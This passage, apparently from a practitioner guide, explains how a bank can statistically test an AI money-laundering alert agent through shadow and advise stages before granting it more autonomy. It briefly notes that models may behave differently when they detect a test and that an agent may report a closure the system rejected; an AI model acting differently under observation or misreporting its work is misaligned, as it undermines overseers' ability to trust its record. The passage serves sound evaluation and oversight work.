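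Sampling becomes impractical for very rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts that finds no harm. That result is 0.77 times as likely at a true harm rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it barely helps an evaluator choose between the two rates. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure.

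It also describes a way to test fewer cases, which is to prove that failure is impossible on most inputs and sample only the rest. If hard rules in software made an error impossible in 90% of cases, 300 clean cases drawn from the other 10% would put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the overall error rate. This is a good reason to build as much of the protection as possible into operating limits.

### When the record contains errors

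The standard textbook interval fails when there are no errors. It extends about two standard errors either side of the observed error rate, and the estimated standard error is then zero, so 300 clean cases would imply an error rate of exactly zero. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a proposed test of agents that manage networks, therefore uses Wilson or Clopper–Pearson intervals. The Clopper–Pearson, or exact binomial, method also works for records with errors. Its upper bound is the error rate at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer errors in *n* cases falls to a chosen level, such as 5%.

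The middle column below comes from *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests automated control policies. The right-hand column applies the same method to the alert agent's stricter gate.

| Errors seen | Cases needed to show a rate below 5%, with 90% confidence | Cases needed to show a rate below 1%, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 299 |
| 1 | 77 | 473 |
| 2 | 105 | 628 |
| 3 | 132 | 773 |

Each error allowed adds about 150 cases to the stricter test. The bank should still plan for some errors, because a test that allows none will usually reject a good agent. An agent with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a miss, but a 46% chance of making three or fewer misses in 773. Under either test, an agent with a true miss rate of 1% has no more than a 5% chance of being promoted.

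### Looking at the results more than once

These figures hold only if the bank chooses the sample size in advance and tests the results once. In practice, managers watch a dashboard and may propose promoting the agent after a good week. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated survey experiments with no real effect and applied a conventional test with a 5% error rate after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. By the end, the test had wrongly found an effect in about 35% of the simulations. A test designed for repeated checks did so in fewer than 5%.

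The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% error allowance among a fixed number of looks. With four looks at 1.25% each, the alert agent would need 437 clean cases at any one look instead of 299. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides an allowance this way for programs that repeatedly rewrite themselves. Its method can accept a new version, find that none is good enough, or return "undecided" when the testing budget runs out, in which case the current version stays. A bank's gate needs an "undecided" result too, so that managers don't treat a lack of evidence as a pass.

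A sequential test lets the bank check the results after every case. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) developed this approach for online experiments so that users could stop at any time without raising the error rate above the stated level. For the alert agent, the bank could start a score at 1, multiply it by 0.998/0.99 after each correct escalation and by 0.2 after each miss, and promote the agent if the score reaches 20. Each factor is the probability of that result at a miss rate of 0.2% divided by its probability at a miss rate of 1%. If the true miss rate is 1% or higher, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same guarantee to audit AI models.

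With no misses, the score reaches 20 after 373 cases. This is 74 more than a single planned look requires, because the score can be checked at any time. Each miss adds about 200 clean cases to the number required. The score is the likelihood ratio from a test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average to choose between two specified hypotheses at given error rates, according to *Empirical Bayes Multistage Testing for Large-Scale Experiments* (2022).

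Restarting the count after every error creates the same problem as repeated looks. Taneja and Weber require a run of consecutive clean approvals and reset the count to zero after a rejection. They calculate that an agent with a 5% failure rate needs 392 approvals on average to achieve the run of 59 that is meant to rule out that rate, while an agent with a 1% failure rate needs about 81. The bad agent takes longer but eventually passes, so the gate needs a limit on the number of attempts.

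The same arithmetic applies when a bank promotes many action classes separately. Taneja and Weber note that if 100 classes are all at the limit of what the operator can tolerate, and each has its own test with a 5% error rate, the operator should expect to promote about five of them wrongly.

### Errors that come in groups

The calculations also assume that cases are independent, and money-laundering alerts often aren't. The bakery may trigger an alert every week, one criminal group may use twenty accounts, and one faulty data feed may hide the branch codes in every file on a given day. If the agent gets one case in such a group right, it will probably get the others right too, so the group provides less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

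A common correction is to divide the number of cases by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each group and *r* is the correlation between errors within a group. If 300 deserving cases come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The bank then has the equivalent of about 158 independent cases, and a clean record puts the miss rate below about 1.9% instead of 1%. This is an approximation, and the bank cannot estimate the correlation from a record with no errors. It is safer to count each customer or linked group once, or to try several plausible values of *r*.

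Rerunning the agent on the same alerts does not solve the problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times and found that, on one benchmark, the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Using several AI models as adjudicators helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families and found that they amounted to about two independent votes.

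Correlation between cases can make a clean record less reassuring than one with a few errors. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show this for some safety scenarios involving nuclear plants and self-driving vehicles. One possible explanation is that a long clean run may mean only that the cases were nearly identical, whereas scattered errors suggest they were varied. They also find that testing is futile if assessors begin with too little confidence in the system, because even favourable results will eventually reduce that confidence.

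### Why the calendar matters

At 40 deserving alerts a week, the alert agent needs seven and a half weeks to collect 300 and almost a year and a half to collect 3,000. The model provider may well replace the model before then, so this agent probably can't collect enough cases to establish a 0.1% bound. A bank ten times as large could collect 300 in less than a week, but it would learn only how the agent performed that week. The sample might not include a month-end, a holiday season when shops deposit unusual amounts of cash, or a new laundering method.

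A gate therefore needs both a minimum number of cases and a minimum period. Goujon adds that a pilot with few recorded actions needs a window longer than 30 days. The bank should also check results week by week, since an agent that makes no errors for ten weeks and then six in the next three may have the same total as one whose errors are evenly spread. A longer trial gives late outcomes more time to reach the log.

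Even a long trial can miss rare cases. If accounts with deposits at distant branches make up 1% of deserving alerts, 300 deserving alerts will contain about three of them, and there is a 5% chance that they will contain none. Even if the agent gets all three right, its error rate for that pattern could still be as high as 63%. The bank can add old or constructed cases to reach the 29 in the table, but it should report them separately, because mixing them with live alerts would distort the overall miss rate. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) likewise limits a reliability certificate to the mix of tasks used to obtain it.

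### Testing the Digital Apprentice rule

The Digital Apprentice has one of the few promotion rules that its designers have written as a formula. Weber and Taneja divide an agent's outputs for one skill into separate windows of equal size and calculate the correction rate, the share of outputs in each window that a person had to correct. To move up a tier, the agent must meet these conditions:

- **Improvement:** the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
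- **Low remaining corrections:** the current rate is at or below a set threshold.
- **Quality:** if a validated scoring system exists, a set share of outputs in the current window reaches an acceptable score.
- **Authorisation:** a person has explicitly approved the promotion.

The first move, from observing to drafting in isolation, needs only an observation period and human approval. Weber and Taneja give no values for the window size, the correction threshold or the quality limits. The test of the rule therefore assumes windows of 100 outputs, a correction threshold of 3%, no scoring system, and an approver who signs whenever the numbers pass.

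| Corrections in four successive windows | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 9, 6, 3 | The agent improved | Pass |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | The agent made no mistakes | Fail |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | The agent was steadily good | Fail |
| 4, 0, 0, 3 | The agent recently got worse | Pass |
| 8, 5, 2, 0 | The agent did not change, but reviewers stopped checking | Pass |

The flawless agent fails because its corrections cannot fall below zero, and it will fail every later check for the same reason. An agent that improves to zero corrections and stays there can pass for at most three windows. If the approver is away for that long, the agent becomes ineligible until it makes mistakes and improves again. The fourth agent passes because the rule ignores the two windows between the ones it compares.

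Random variation can also let an agent pass without improving. An agent with a constant true correction rate of 2% has about a 39% chance of passing any one check. An agent with a constant rate of 5%, well above the threshold, has a 21% chance. If the bank checks in three successive windows, the agent with the 5% rate has a 51% chance of passing at least once.

The last agent in the table shows the rule's most serious weakness, which is that it cannot distinguish good work from inattentive review. Weber and Taneja recommend monitoring reviewers' engagement and running periodic seeded checks, but their promotion formula includes neither. A quality score can reveal the problem only if the scoring system detects errors that the agent misses.

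A bank could repair the rule by replacing the improvement condition with a requirement that the correction rate has not risen by more than a stated margin. Wang and colleagues use a similar "no loss" condition for tasks where a new version does not have to be better. The bank should also compare the threshold with the upper bound on the correction rate, not the observed rate. Three corrections in 100 outputs are consistent with a true rate as high as 7.6%, and the bank would need at least 99 outputs with no corrections to show a rate below 3%. A wrong closure and a clumsy sentence each count as one correction under the formula, so the bank should count them separately.

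Even accurate correction rates would not measure how often the agent would fail if it acted alone, which the bank needs to know before promoting it. Taneja and Weber concede that a record of approved actions shows how often the agent fails while people are filtering out its mistakes. Because promotion removes that filter, the bank has to estimate the failure rate without it by adjudicating a random sample of the agent's original recommendations, both those that analysts accepted and those they changed.

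## Running and scoring the shadow stage

The shadow stage shows a bank the agent's uncorrected answers, provided the agent and the analysts never see each other's work. Checking whether those answers are right is harder, because on most alerts both the agent and the analyst choose "close" and nobody reviews the alert again.

### Setting up the run

A test on old alerts should come before live running. *Progressive autonomy* (Perelman, 2026), a guide from the compliance-software company Unit21, recommends running a newly configured agent on historical alerts before connecting it to a live queue. This is an easy way to find broken instructions and missing data. It cannot replace live running, because staff have often completed and corrected old case files since the original decision.

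The agent then receives each new alert at the same time as the analysts' queue, with the same data the analysts can open. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* treats silent evaluation as a formal stage of medical research because live data reflect the real mix of cases, variation in how staff collect information and workflow, any of which older data may lack. For the alert agent, live data include month-end peaks, half-completed customer files and days when the branch codes fail to arrive.

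The bank removes write access from the agent's credentials, so the agent can search, classify, compare and draft but cannot write back to any system. *The Integrator Advantage* calls this a "read-first" agent. Someone should then log in with those credentials and confirm that attempts to close a dummy case, add a note and send an email all fail. Reading can also have side effects. A lookup may slow the case system at a busy hour, trigger a paid search at an outside data provider, or mark a file as recently viewed, which shows an analyst that the agent has opened it.

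The agent's answer has to be final before the analyst decides. The bank can record the answer, its time and a content hash in a log that neither the agent nor the analysts can edit. In the bakery's case, the agent answered before the analyst did. If it had run overnight, the file would have contained her decision and her note about the two branches, and the agent could have scored well by copying her. An answer that arrives after the analyst's should count as a timeout, since in the advise stage it would come too late to help.

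Staff must not see the agent's answers. This includes team leaders, because a manager who knows that the agent flagged an alert may ask an analyst to take another look. Analysts will usually know that a trial is running and may take more care than normal, especially if they have to write a reason for every closure. The bank can check for this by comparing the share of alerts they escalate before and during the trial.

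If the bank has to fix the agent, the record starts again. Wu's error monitor ran in shadow for 26 days without raising a flag, but it had raised a false alarm on its first live run, before the official window opened. It mistook a star-rating field, which about ten sources legitimately repeated, for a sign of fabricated text. The monitor had passed its offline tests, including four clean cases with no false alarms, yet this error would have recurred every day. Wu corrected the rule the same day and reran the tests before starting the count. Wu also set the rules for excluding unusual days before reading the data, so a day when the host machine was shut down could not be kept or dropped to suit the result.

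### Adjudicating the answers

Adjudicators work from the snapshot of what was available on the day, without seeing the agent's or the analyst's answer. If they receive only disagreements, they know that someone got each file wrong, and they may look harder for a reason to escalate. The bank should therefore mix in cases on which the two agreed, as Perelman recommends.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows, gives a good model for this kind of review. To check an automatic labeller that marked an agent's statements as grounded or ungrounded in the evidence, two reviewers judged a sample of 60 statements with each label. They saw the same evidence in different orders and did not know the labels, which run a statement came from, what happened later in the conversation or what the other reviewer had answered. They agreed on 114 of the 120 statements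 and settled the other six while still blind to the labels.

Both reviewers confirmed all 60 "grounded" labels in the sample, but of the 60 "ungrounded" labels, one reviewer confirmed only 32 and the other only 30. Reviewing only the flagged statements would have revealed the false alarms but not any problems the labeller missed. Even with no errors found in 60 cases, the error rate among the statements the labeller passed could still be almost 5%.

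Over eight weeks, the invented bank's 16,000 alerts fall into four groups.

| Agent | Analyst | Alerts | Found to deserve escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate | Escalate | 400 | 280 |
| Escalate | Close | 368 | 24 |
| Close | Escalate | 232 | 16 |
| Close | Close | 15,000 | None in a random sample of 1,000 |

The bank adjudicates every alert in the first three groups and 1,000 from the last, for a total of 2,000 reviews, or 250 a week. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would occupy more than one and a half full-time reviewers. This is the main cost of the stage, and a bank that has not budgeted for it will be tempted to score the agent against its staff instead.

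Some alerts will have no clear answer. When two adjudicators still disagree after discussion, the bank can mark the alert as a close call and calculate the scores both ways. If the agent passes one way but not the other, the bank should treat the result as undecided.

### Three yardsticks

Agreement with staff is the easiest measure to collect, but a high rate can be misleading. The agent and analysts gave the same answer on 15,400 of the 16,000 alerts, or 96.3%. An agent that closed every alert would have agreed with the analysts on 15,368, or 96.1%.

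Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds chance, so an agent that closed every alert would score zero. It is (*observed* − *expected*) / (1 − *expected*), where *expected* is the agreement that would result if the agent and the analysts kept their escalation rates but chose alerts at random. The agent escalated 4.8% of alerts and the analysts 3.95%, so the expected agreement is 91.6% and kappa is 0.55.

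*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found the same effect in a program that detects whether an AI agent checked its own work. Human reviewers judged that the agent had not checked its work in 75 of 81 runs. The program agreed with the reviewers on 67 runs (83%), with a kappa of only 0.29. Answering "no" every time would have matched the reviewers on 93% of runs.

Agreement also treats the analysts as correct, and kappa does not fix that. The analysts escalated 632 alerts and the agent closed 232 of them, so measured against the analysts, it missed 37% of escalations. But the adjudicators decided that 216 of the 232 were harmless, so most of these apparent misses were the analysts' false alarms. Shahid and colleagues include agreement with human decisions in their recommended evidence for promotion, but warn against treating a person's correction as ground truth, since reviewers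 can be inconsistent, biased or rushed. Agreement is still worth plotting every day, because a sudden fall may mean that a data feed has broken, and the bank can notice the fall without waiting for an adjudicator.

Measured against the adjudicated answers, the agent caught 304 of the 320 alerts known to deserve escalation, but it also escalated 464 harmless ones. It was right on 15,520 alerts, or 97%, while closing every alert would have scored 98%. It missed 16 of the 320, or 5%, with a 95% upper bound of 7.5% by the exact binomial method described earlier. That upper bound is below the 10% limit at the first gate, and the agent's rate of wrong escalations, 3%, is below the 15% limit.

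The analysts can be scored from the same table. They missed 24 of the 320 and wrongly escalated 336 alerts. The bank counts one miss as equal to 100 wrong escalations, which gives an error score of 2,064 for the agent, 2,736 for the analysts and 32,000 for closing every alert. But the bank should not announce that the agent beats its staff. The comparison of misses rests on only 40 cases, 16 missed by the agent alone and 24 by the analysts alone. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time.

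Later outcomes are the most attractive measure because they don't depend on anyone's opinion, and in some fields they work well. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes how Great Ormond Street Hospital in London silently ran a model that predicted how long children admitted to its heart services would stay. Every child eventually left the service, so the researchers could compare the stored predictions with the actual lengths of stay.

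In money-laundering work, most of the log's outcome fields stay blank, and which ones get filled depends on what the analysts did. If their escalations led to 200 suspicious-activity reports, the bank could expect about eight inquiries at the 4% follow-up rate mentioned earlier. All of them would concern cases the analysts had escalated, so the bank would learn almost nothing about the alerts it closed.

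The few outcomes that concern closed alerts are valuable, so the bank should search for them. The Wolfsberg Group's *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, published by an association of large international banks in 2024, suggests using reports that began elsewhere, such as referrals by front-line staff, to assess missed cases. The invented bank can match its closed alerts against later branch referrals, police requests and questions from other banks. It should adjudicate any matched alert again using the original snapshot, because the customer may have done nothing suspicious until after the alert was closed.

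### Errors that both sides missed

The 5% miss rate covers only alerts that someone identified as deserving escalation. If the agent and the analyst both closed an alert that deserved escalation, it appears in neither the 16 misses nor the 320 deserving alerts unless an adjudicator happens to draw it for review.

The re-review of 1,000 joint closures found no errors. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of such closures could still be wrong, and 0.3% of 15,000 is 45. Adding them to both parts of the fraction gives

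(16 + 45) / (320 + 45) = 61 / 365 = 16.7%.

The agent that seemed to miss one deserving alert in twenty may therefore have missed one in six, or 17%, which is well outside the gate. The true number of hidden misses could also be zero, and the evidence so far does not rule out either possibility. The 17% figure treats the 16 known misses as exact, so an upper bound on the agent's future miss rate would be higher.

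The direct remedy is a larger sample. To bring the figure down to 10%, the bank could allow no more than about 17 hidden misses, and it would need roughly 2,500 re-reviews without an error to show that. It would need more re-reviews to leave a margin for chance in the known misses. If the bank had found one error in the 1,000 reviews, the best estimate would be 15 hidden misses and a miss rate of 9%, but the upper limits would be about 71 and 22%.

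The bank can estimate how many deserving alerts both the agent and the analysts missed by borrowing a method from wildlife biology, where researchers estimate a population from the overlap between two counts. The agent and the analysts caught the same 280 deserving alerts, the agent alone caught 24, and the analysts alone caught 16. If their misses were unrelated, the number that both missed would be about 24 × 16 / 280, or 1.4. But their misses are probably related, because they read the same file. If the branch codes are absent, for example, neither can see that the bakery used two distant branches. The bank can report 1.4 as an optimistic estimate but should not rely on it when deciding whether to promote the agent.

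*Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) had the same limit in a different task. Reviewers who pruned the agent's list of research findings could judge what it had proposed but not what it had missed. The researchers therefore compared the agent's search for scholars' online profiles with separate human searches. In one comparison, the person and the agent each found 82% of 33 profiles. In another, the person found 85% of 46 profiles and the agent found 76%, mainly because the agent could not search Google Scholar. These percentages are shares of a pooled reference list, so they don't account for profiles missing from that list.

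The bank can also look for joint misses with a method that neither the agent nor the analysts used. For example, a simple rule could search all 15,000 closures for cash deposited at distant branches on the same day. The Wolfsberg Group similarly argues that banks testing their monitoring systems for missed activity would learn more by trying an entirely new model than by slightly lowering an existing threshold, for example by 10%, as they usually do. Targeted searches find more errors per hour than random ones. But they provide little information about the closures they leave out, so the bank still needs the random sample to calculate its bound.

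Hidden misses matter less if the bank only wants to know whether the agent is better than its staff. Each joint miss counts equally against both, so the comparison still depends on the 16 and the 24. A bank could reasonably base its first gate on this comparison, requiring that the agent's misses exceed the analysts' by no more than a stated margin. It should then avoid claiming that the agent's miss rate is 5%.

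Joint closures become more important as the agent gains authority. At the highest level of Perelman's ladder, the agent closes low-risk alerts that it and the bank's historical data "agree are clear false positives". Past decisions on these alerts are the least likely to have been checked again. Perelman recommends that people review a random sample of automatic closures, but it is safest to start sampling joint closures in the shadow stage, when the agent cannot yet close alerts itself.

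### Suspicious activity that staff missed

For each of the 24 alerts that the agent escalated and the analysts closed, an adjudicator has now concluded that an investigator should look at the customer, and the bank may have to file a report. So although the agent's output has no effect during shadow running, what the bank learns from checking it can have legal consequences.

The 30-day filing deadline makes prompt adjudication important. If the bank waited until the end of the eight weeks to adjudicate, an alert from the first day would be 56 days old before anyone examined it. The longer an alert sits unread in the log, the weaker any argument that logging it did not amount to detection. That argument is hard to sustain once an adjudicator has agreed with the agent. The bank should therefore adjudicate these alerts within days and agree the procedure with its lawyers before the trial.

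A confirmed case can go to an investigator outside the alert team so the original analyst does not learn the agent's answer. The analyst's first decision stays in the log for scoring. If the missed cases show a pattern, such as analysts overlooking distant branches, the bank has to correct it, even though new training will change the comparison between analysts and agent. The bank can record the date of the training and score the weeks before and after it separately.

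Managers may worry that a trial will produce a written record of their own staff's failures. Five US agencies (FinCEN, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the National Credit Union Administration) addressed that worry in their December 2018 *Joint Statement on Innovative Efforts to Combat Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*. They said that if a bank tests an AI-based monitoring system and finds suspicious activity that its existing process missed, they will not automatically assume that the existing process is deficient. Examiners can still reach that conclusion on the facts, and the statement did not relax the duty to report.

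The statement still appears to be in use. FinCEN (2026) cites it in a proposed rule of April 2026 and describes its encouragement of responsible innovation as "building on longstanding guidance". FinCEN adds that institutions that experiment responsibly will face no additional risk of enforcement or significant supervisory action solely because they used new technology. It also accepts that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, so 24 missed alerts would not by themselves show that a bank's programme had failed.

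The same proposal gives a bank good reason not to ignore the results. Its examples of failing to carry out a programme include consistently ignoring warnings that the programme is seriously deficient. Under the proposal, a bank may learn of such problems from independent testing, management reports or its own personnel, and it risks action if it does not reasonably address them. The adjudicated results of a shadow trial seem to be the kind of warning the proposal describes.

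*Modernizing AML/CFT FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reforms to Program Requirements* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Day, cautions that the proposal's references to innovation may influence regulators but are not safe harbours. The rules were still unfinished in late October 2026. By then the Federal Reserve, which had not joined the April proposal, had issued a similar one, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

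### The case against parallel running

Some experts on bank monitoring systems think parallel running is out of date. In its 2024 statement, the Wolfsberg Group asked regulators to reject parallel running when banks change monitoring systems. Its August 2025 follow-up, *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, calls the parallel run "an artefact of a less advanced testing environment". The group prefers to test a new model on historical data against newly chosen measures of success.

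The group argues that a new system should find different things. If a bank judges it by whether it reproduces every report the old system led to, the bank will keep its old habits, including filing reports mainly to avoid criticism. The group therefore accepts that a better system may miss some activity that the bank once called suspicious. It still sees some value in comparing the two systems. A bank that already rates the quality of its reports should examine those that the old system found and the new one missed, and have experts assess a sample of the new system's additional alerts.

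This is a strong argument against using agreement as the pass mark, and the invented bank's figures support it, but it is a weaker argument against shadowing an agent that triages alerts. The group is discussing systems that generate alerts, and running two of those at once can create a second queue for staff. The alert agent reads the existing queue and adds work only for adjudicators. Historical data also contain the old process's decisions, so a backtest counts every past closure as correct unless someone adjudicates it. A backtest also cannot show whether the agent gets its data on time.

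Part II remains on the Wolfsberg Group's list of current resources, which also includes guidance from 2026. It supports its position partly by quoting a 2021 statement by US agencies on how banks should manage the risk of anti-money-laundering models. Guidance from the Federal Reserve (2026) superseded that statement in April 2026. A bank that cites Part II to justify a lighter test should check the newer guidance first.

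### Published trials

Several groups have published trials that they call silent, shadow or production tests. The trials differ in who could see the output and what the researchers used as the right answer, and how much each trial can prove depends on both.

| Trial | Cases and period | Who saw the output | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Ormond Street Hospital | 1,052 admissions, January to June 2024 | Hidden from clinicians | Actual length of stay |
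| Wu's error monitor | 26 daily runs, June to July 2026 | No effect on scores or alerts | Conditions set in advance |
| Antibiotic choices | 493 past admissions | No effect on care | A prescribing framework set in advance |
| Money-mule detection | 302 alerts in one month | Three full-time analysts | The analysts' own verdicts |

The hospital's design is the cleanest. The model made its prediction at admission, the hospital stored the prediction out of sight, and the researchers calculated accuracy, precision and sensitivity for each month.

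*Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* describes its design as "shadow-mode", but it used completed admissions, so it was closer to a backtest. The model's choices followed the prescribing framework more closely than the clinicians' did, with fewer unnecessarily broad drugs by the framework's standard and slightly lower costs. The researchers measured no patient outcomes and drew no conclusion about safety or benefit. They propose a shadow trial on new patients and then a trial in which clinicians use the recommendations, the same order a bank would follow.

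The money-mule system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* comes from live anti-money-laundering work. The trial was not silent, because analysts saw the alerts along with explanations written by a language model. They said the explanations reduced the mental effort of triage and drew their attention to warning signs they did not normally monitor. The explanations may therefore have influenced the verdicts that the researchers used to score the system. The high share of genuine alerts also does not measure how many mules the system missed.

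No bank appears to have published a silent trial of an alert-triage agent that includes an adjudicated miss rate and a sample of the alerts that both the agent and the analyst closed. Until one does, a firm has no outside benchmark for the thresholds it sets for leaving the shadow stage.

### What shadow running cannot show

Even a perfect shadow trial does not test the consequences of an agent's decisions. This matters little for the alert agent, which makes one choice per alert, but it matters a lot for an agent that emails customers about late payments. The customer replies to the clerk's email, so by the second step the agent is reading a different conversation from the one it would have had.

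The bank can partly solve this in two ways. It can reset the agent to the real case history before each step and score only its next action. That gives a fair score for single steps but not for whole cases. If the agent were right on 95% of steps and its errors were independent, it would get through ten steps without an error only about 60% of the time. The bank can instead simulate the customer's replies, which lets the agent finish the case, but the score then depends on how realistic those replies are.

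A milder form of the problem affects the alert agent. When an analyst escalates an alert, an investigator may call the branch and learn something that was not in the file, but no one makes that call for an alert that only the agent escalates unless the bank refers the case afterwards. The scoring is still fair because the bank defines a deserving alert using only the information available that day. However, the bank cannot tell from the scores how many of the agent's extra escalations would have led an investigator to a useful finding.

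Shadow running also leaves the agent's write operations untested. *The Agentic Shift*, a practitioner's account, describes an agent that sorted and resolved business customers' support tickets. In three weeks of shadow running, it agreed with human staff over 90% of the time. On its third day in production, the ticketing system began returning intermittent errors. The agent had no retry limit, so it kept retrying and wrote duplicate updates to the customer database. These updates triggered automatic replies, which generated new tickets. By the time someone noticed, there were about 200 phantom tickets, and two customers had each received five emails about an issue closed two days earlier.

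This is one person's account of one system, but other agents can fail the same way. The agent's judgement about tickets may have been as good as the shadow record suggested. It mishandled failed writes, which shadow mode could not reveal because the agent never wrote anything in that mode. A bank can test for this in a copy of its case system by making some writes time out, locking records and returning a success message for a change that did not take effect. It should then check the records themselves, because an agent may report a closure that the case system silently rejected.

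Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so a model that behaves well in shadow mode may still misbehave once it has real authority.

The trial also does not show how anyone else will respond to the agent. Launderers who learn which deposits it closes may make more of them. In trading, shadow running has the same weakness as paper trading, because a simulated order does not move the price. The analysts have not yet read any of the agent's recommendations, so the bank cannot know whether they will catch its 16 misses or start to repeat them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow running for high-risk uses. For features that directly influence what people do, it recommends limited rollouts with close monitoring and stopping criteria that the organisation has set in advance.

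## Running and scoring the advise stage

In the advise stage, the analyst sees the agent's answer before she decides, so her decision is no longer an independent check on that answer. If she closes an alert that the agent recommended closing, the log doesn't show whether she reached that view herself or followed the recommendation.

This can make an agent look better when it has not improved. In the shadow run, the bank found the agent's 16 known misses because analysts who could not see its answers escalated those alerts. Suppose the agent makes the same 16 misses in the advise stage, and the analysts now accept every "close". Those alerts join about 15,200 others that both the agent and the analysts closed. A random re-review of 1,000 of these closed alerts would find about one of the misses on average, with a one-in-three chance of finding none. If it found none, the agent's known miss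 rate would fall from 5% to zero, even though the bank would be missing 16 alerts that its analysts used to catch.

### Too much trust and too little

Reviewers can rely on the agent's advice too much or too little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. An analyst with this bias may accept a wrong "close" recommendation. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use algorithmic predictions, and it may lead an analyst to overrule a correct "escalate". *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) attributes this aversion partly to people's low tolerance for an algorithm's mistakes, and notes that it occurs even where the algorithm's decisions lead to better outcomes.

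A wrong "close" gives no sign that anything has failed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch such errors. They had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the automatic checks, and the instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

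Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A bank choosing reviewers should therefore value experience of money-laundering cases above familiarity with AI tools.

A study closer to financial work had better results. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked 66 law students to review debt-collection cases in which a court had ruled for the creditor by default. The researchers randomly gave some students an AI assistant that recommended whether each legal requirement was satisfied and quoted the relevant passages from the filings. Students with the assistant were 25.9% faster and, averaged across the requirements, 5.3 percentage points more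 accurate. They sometimes accepted wrong recommendations on points that unaided students judged correctly, but caught most of the assistant's errors. On six of the seven requirements, they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone.

The difference between the two studies may come from how hard the answers were to check. A student could compare a payment date with the quoted filing, while a programmer had to think of a case that would break the code. Alerts vary in the same way. An analyst can quickly check whether a customer made a deposit, but needs much longer to decide whether the agent has overlooked a pattern.

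Many older experiments may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did work that matched their jobs. This is encouraging for banks, but how reviewers behave over time remains uncertain. The law students worked for one four-hour session, while an analyst may review similar alerts for months.

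There is also evidence that people underuse good advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a laboratory study in which algorithmic recommendations made people's predictions more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm's. In another study, participants changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7% of cases. This does not prove distrust, because some of their predictions may already have matched the advice. The bank has to find out whether its own analysts rely on advice too much or too little, and by how much.

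### Designing the review

The bank first has to decide whether analysts see the agent's recommendation before or after forming their own view. Showing it first saves time, because the analyst can go straight to checking it. Showing it afterwards preserves an independent decision on every alert and lets the bank measure how often the recommendation changes the analyst's decision, but the analyst has to review every alert in full. An analyst who handles 200 alerts in a 40-hour week has 12 minutes for each, and showing the recommendation afterwards saves none of that time. The bank can show the recommendation first on most alerts and afterwards on a random share, plus any types of alert it considers especially risky.

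The evidence shown on screen also affects how people check an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. The final display set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. Participants often said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One participant trusted a log that listed three items added to an online order, although the basket contained only two.

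For the bakery, a table of deposits by date, amount and branch, taken directly from the bank's records, would therefore be better than a paragraph about seasonal bread sales. The table should include facts that count against the recommendation. The table won't help if the branch codes are missing, so the screen should also mark missing data.

However, more information is not always better. *Credit where credit is due*, published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in February 2025, tested whether consumers could spot errors in algorithm-assisted credit decisions, some caused by incorrect data and others by flawed decision logic. According to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, listing the data used made incorrect inputs harder to spot but helped people challenge flawed logic. The result may not carry over to trained analysts, but it is still a good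 reason to test a display with both kinds of error before adopting it.

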